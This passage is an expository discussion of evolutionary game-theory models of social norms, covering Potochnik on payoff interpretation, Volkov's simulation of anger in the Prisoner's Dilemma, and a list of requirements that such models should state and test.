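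Potochnik adds that even biologists can be unclear about what the parts of a model represent. A payoff may stand for an animal's lifetime reproductive success or only for the immediate result of one encounter. A strategy may be an inherited trait or something the animal learns. She discusses Joan Roughgarden's example of two birds that share a nest. If one guards while the other forages, the guard gets a payoff of 4 and the forager, who is more exposed to predators, gets 2. If both guard, each gets 1, and if both forage, each gets 0. Selection on a fixed tendency to guard or forage would lead to one bird always guarding. Birds that can bargain might take turns instead, and each would average 3.

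The forager might also punish a partner that always guards, in which case the 4 is more than guarding is worth over a lifetime. Similarly, a Hawk in a quarrel over prices may win 2 dollars today but lose customers next month, so a modeller has to decide over what period to count the money. Potochnik also warns against concluding that learning is unimportant because a model leaves it out, since modellers often omit one influence to study another more closely.

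### Behaviour and morality

As Kitcher objected, even a well-supported model of equal division may not explain a sense of justice. Alexander goes further and argues that no evolutionary game model can explain morality, because someone could always read it as an account of behaviour alone. People who punished cheats as a policy, without anger, would fit the model as well as people who punished them in anger.

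Volkov replies that modellers can represent moral emotions by their effects. Anger, for example, makes a person more inclined to punish a wrong. In a simulation of 200 people playing the Prisoner's Dilemma on a network, one type of person feels anger and the other doesn't. Angry people dislike being cheated and sometimes punish the cheat. Punishing involves a loss but also gives them satisfaction. They may still defect, so the model separates having a moral emotion from behaving well. Volkov calls the model crude and presents it only as proof that such a model can be built.

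The proposal makes clear what the model is supposed to explain, but not what its payoffs measure. In one of Volkov's examples, an angry cooperator who is cheated gets 1 from the game, loses 0.1 through distress and 0.5 by punishing, and gains 1.5 in satisfaction, for a total of 1.9. An unemotional cooperator gets 1. Volkov says the change from one type to the other represents natural selection, but satisfaction doesn't produce offspring. Without the two emotional terms, the angry cooperator would get only 0.5. To explain why anger evolved, the model would need to show that anger brings some other benefit, such as deterring future cheats.

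### What a model must state and test

These arguments suggest some minimum requirements for a social model that its author offers as evidence about the world:

- It should state whether it explains the origin of a norm, its persistence or the feelings attached to it.
- It should state what a payoff measures, over what period, and how it changes what people do.
- It should report which results depend on the updating rule, the game, the pattern of meetings and the starting shares. The alternatives tested should include learning that doesn't follow payoffs.
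- If it claims that a norm was likely to arise, it should give evidence for the starting point and show that the change could happen in the time available.
- It should predict something that its author didn't use in building it and that could turn out to be false.

Topaz partly meets the last requirement. The model's payoffs are growth rates, but its explanations need not be circular. Researchers could measure how fast each response spreads or declines when nearly everyone uses one of the others, then use those six rates to predict how mixed populations change and check whether the prediction holds. If defenders spread among people who punish confrontation, for instance, the model's central assumption would be wrong. None of the studies that Topaz cites measures these rates. Survey experiments show that voters often punish undemocratic candidates only weakly, and other studies show that uncivil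 or violent confrontation can reduce support, but nobody has directly tested whether the same people respond in both ways.
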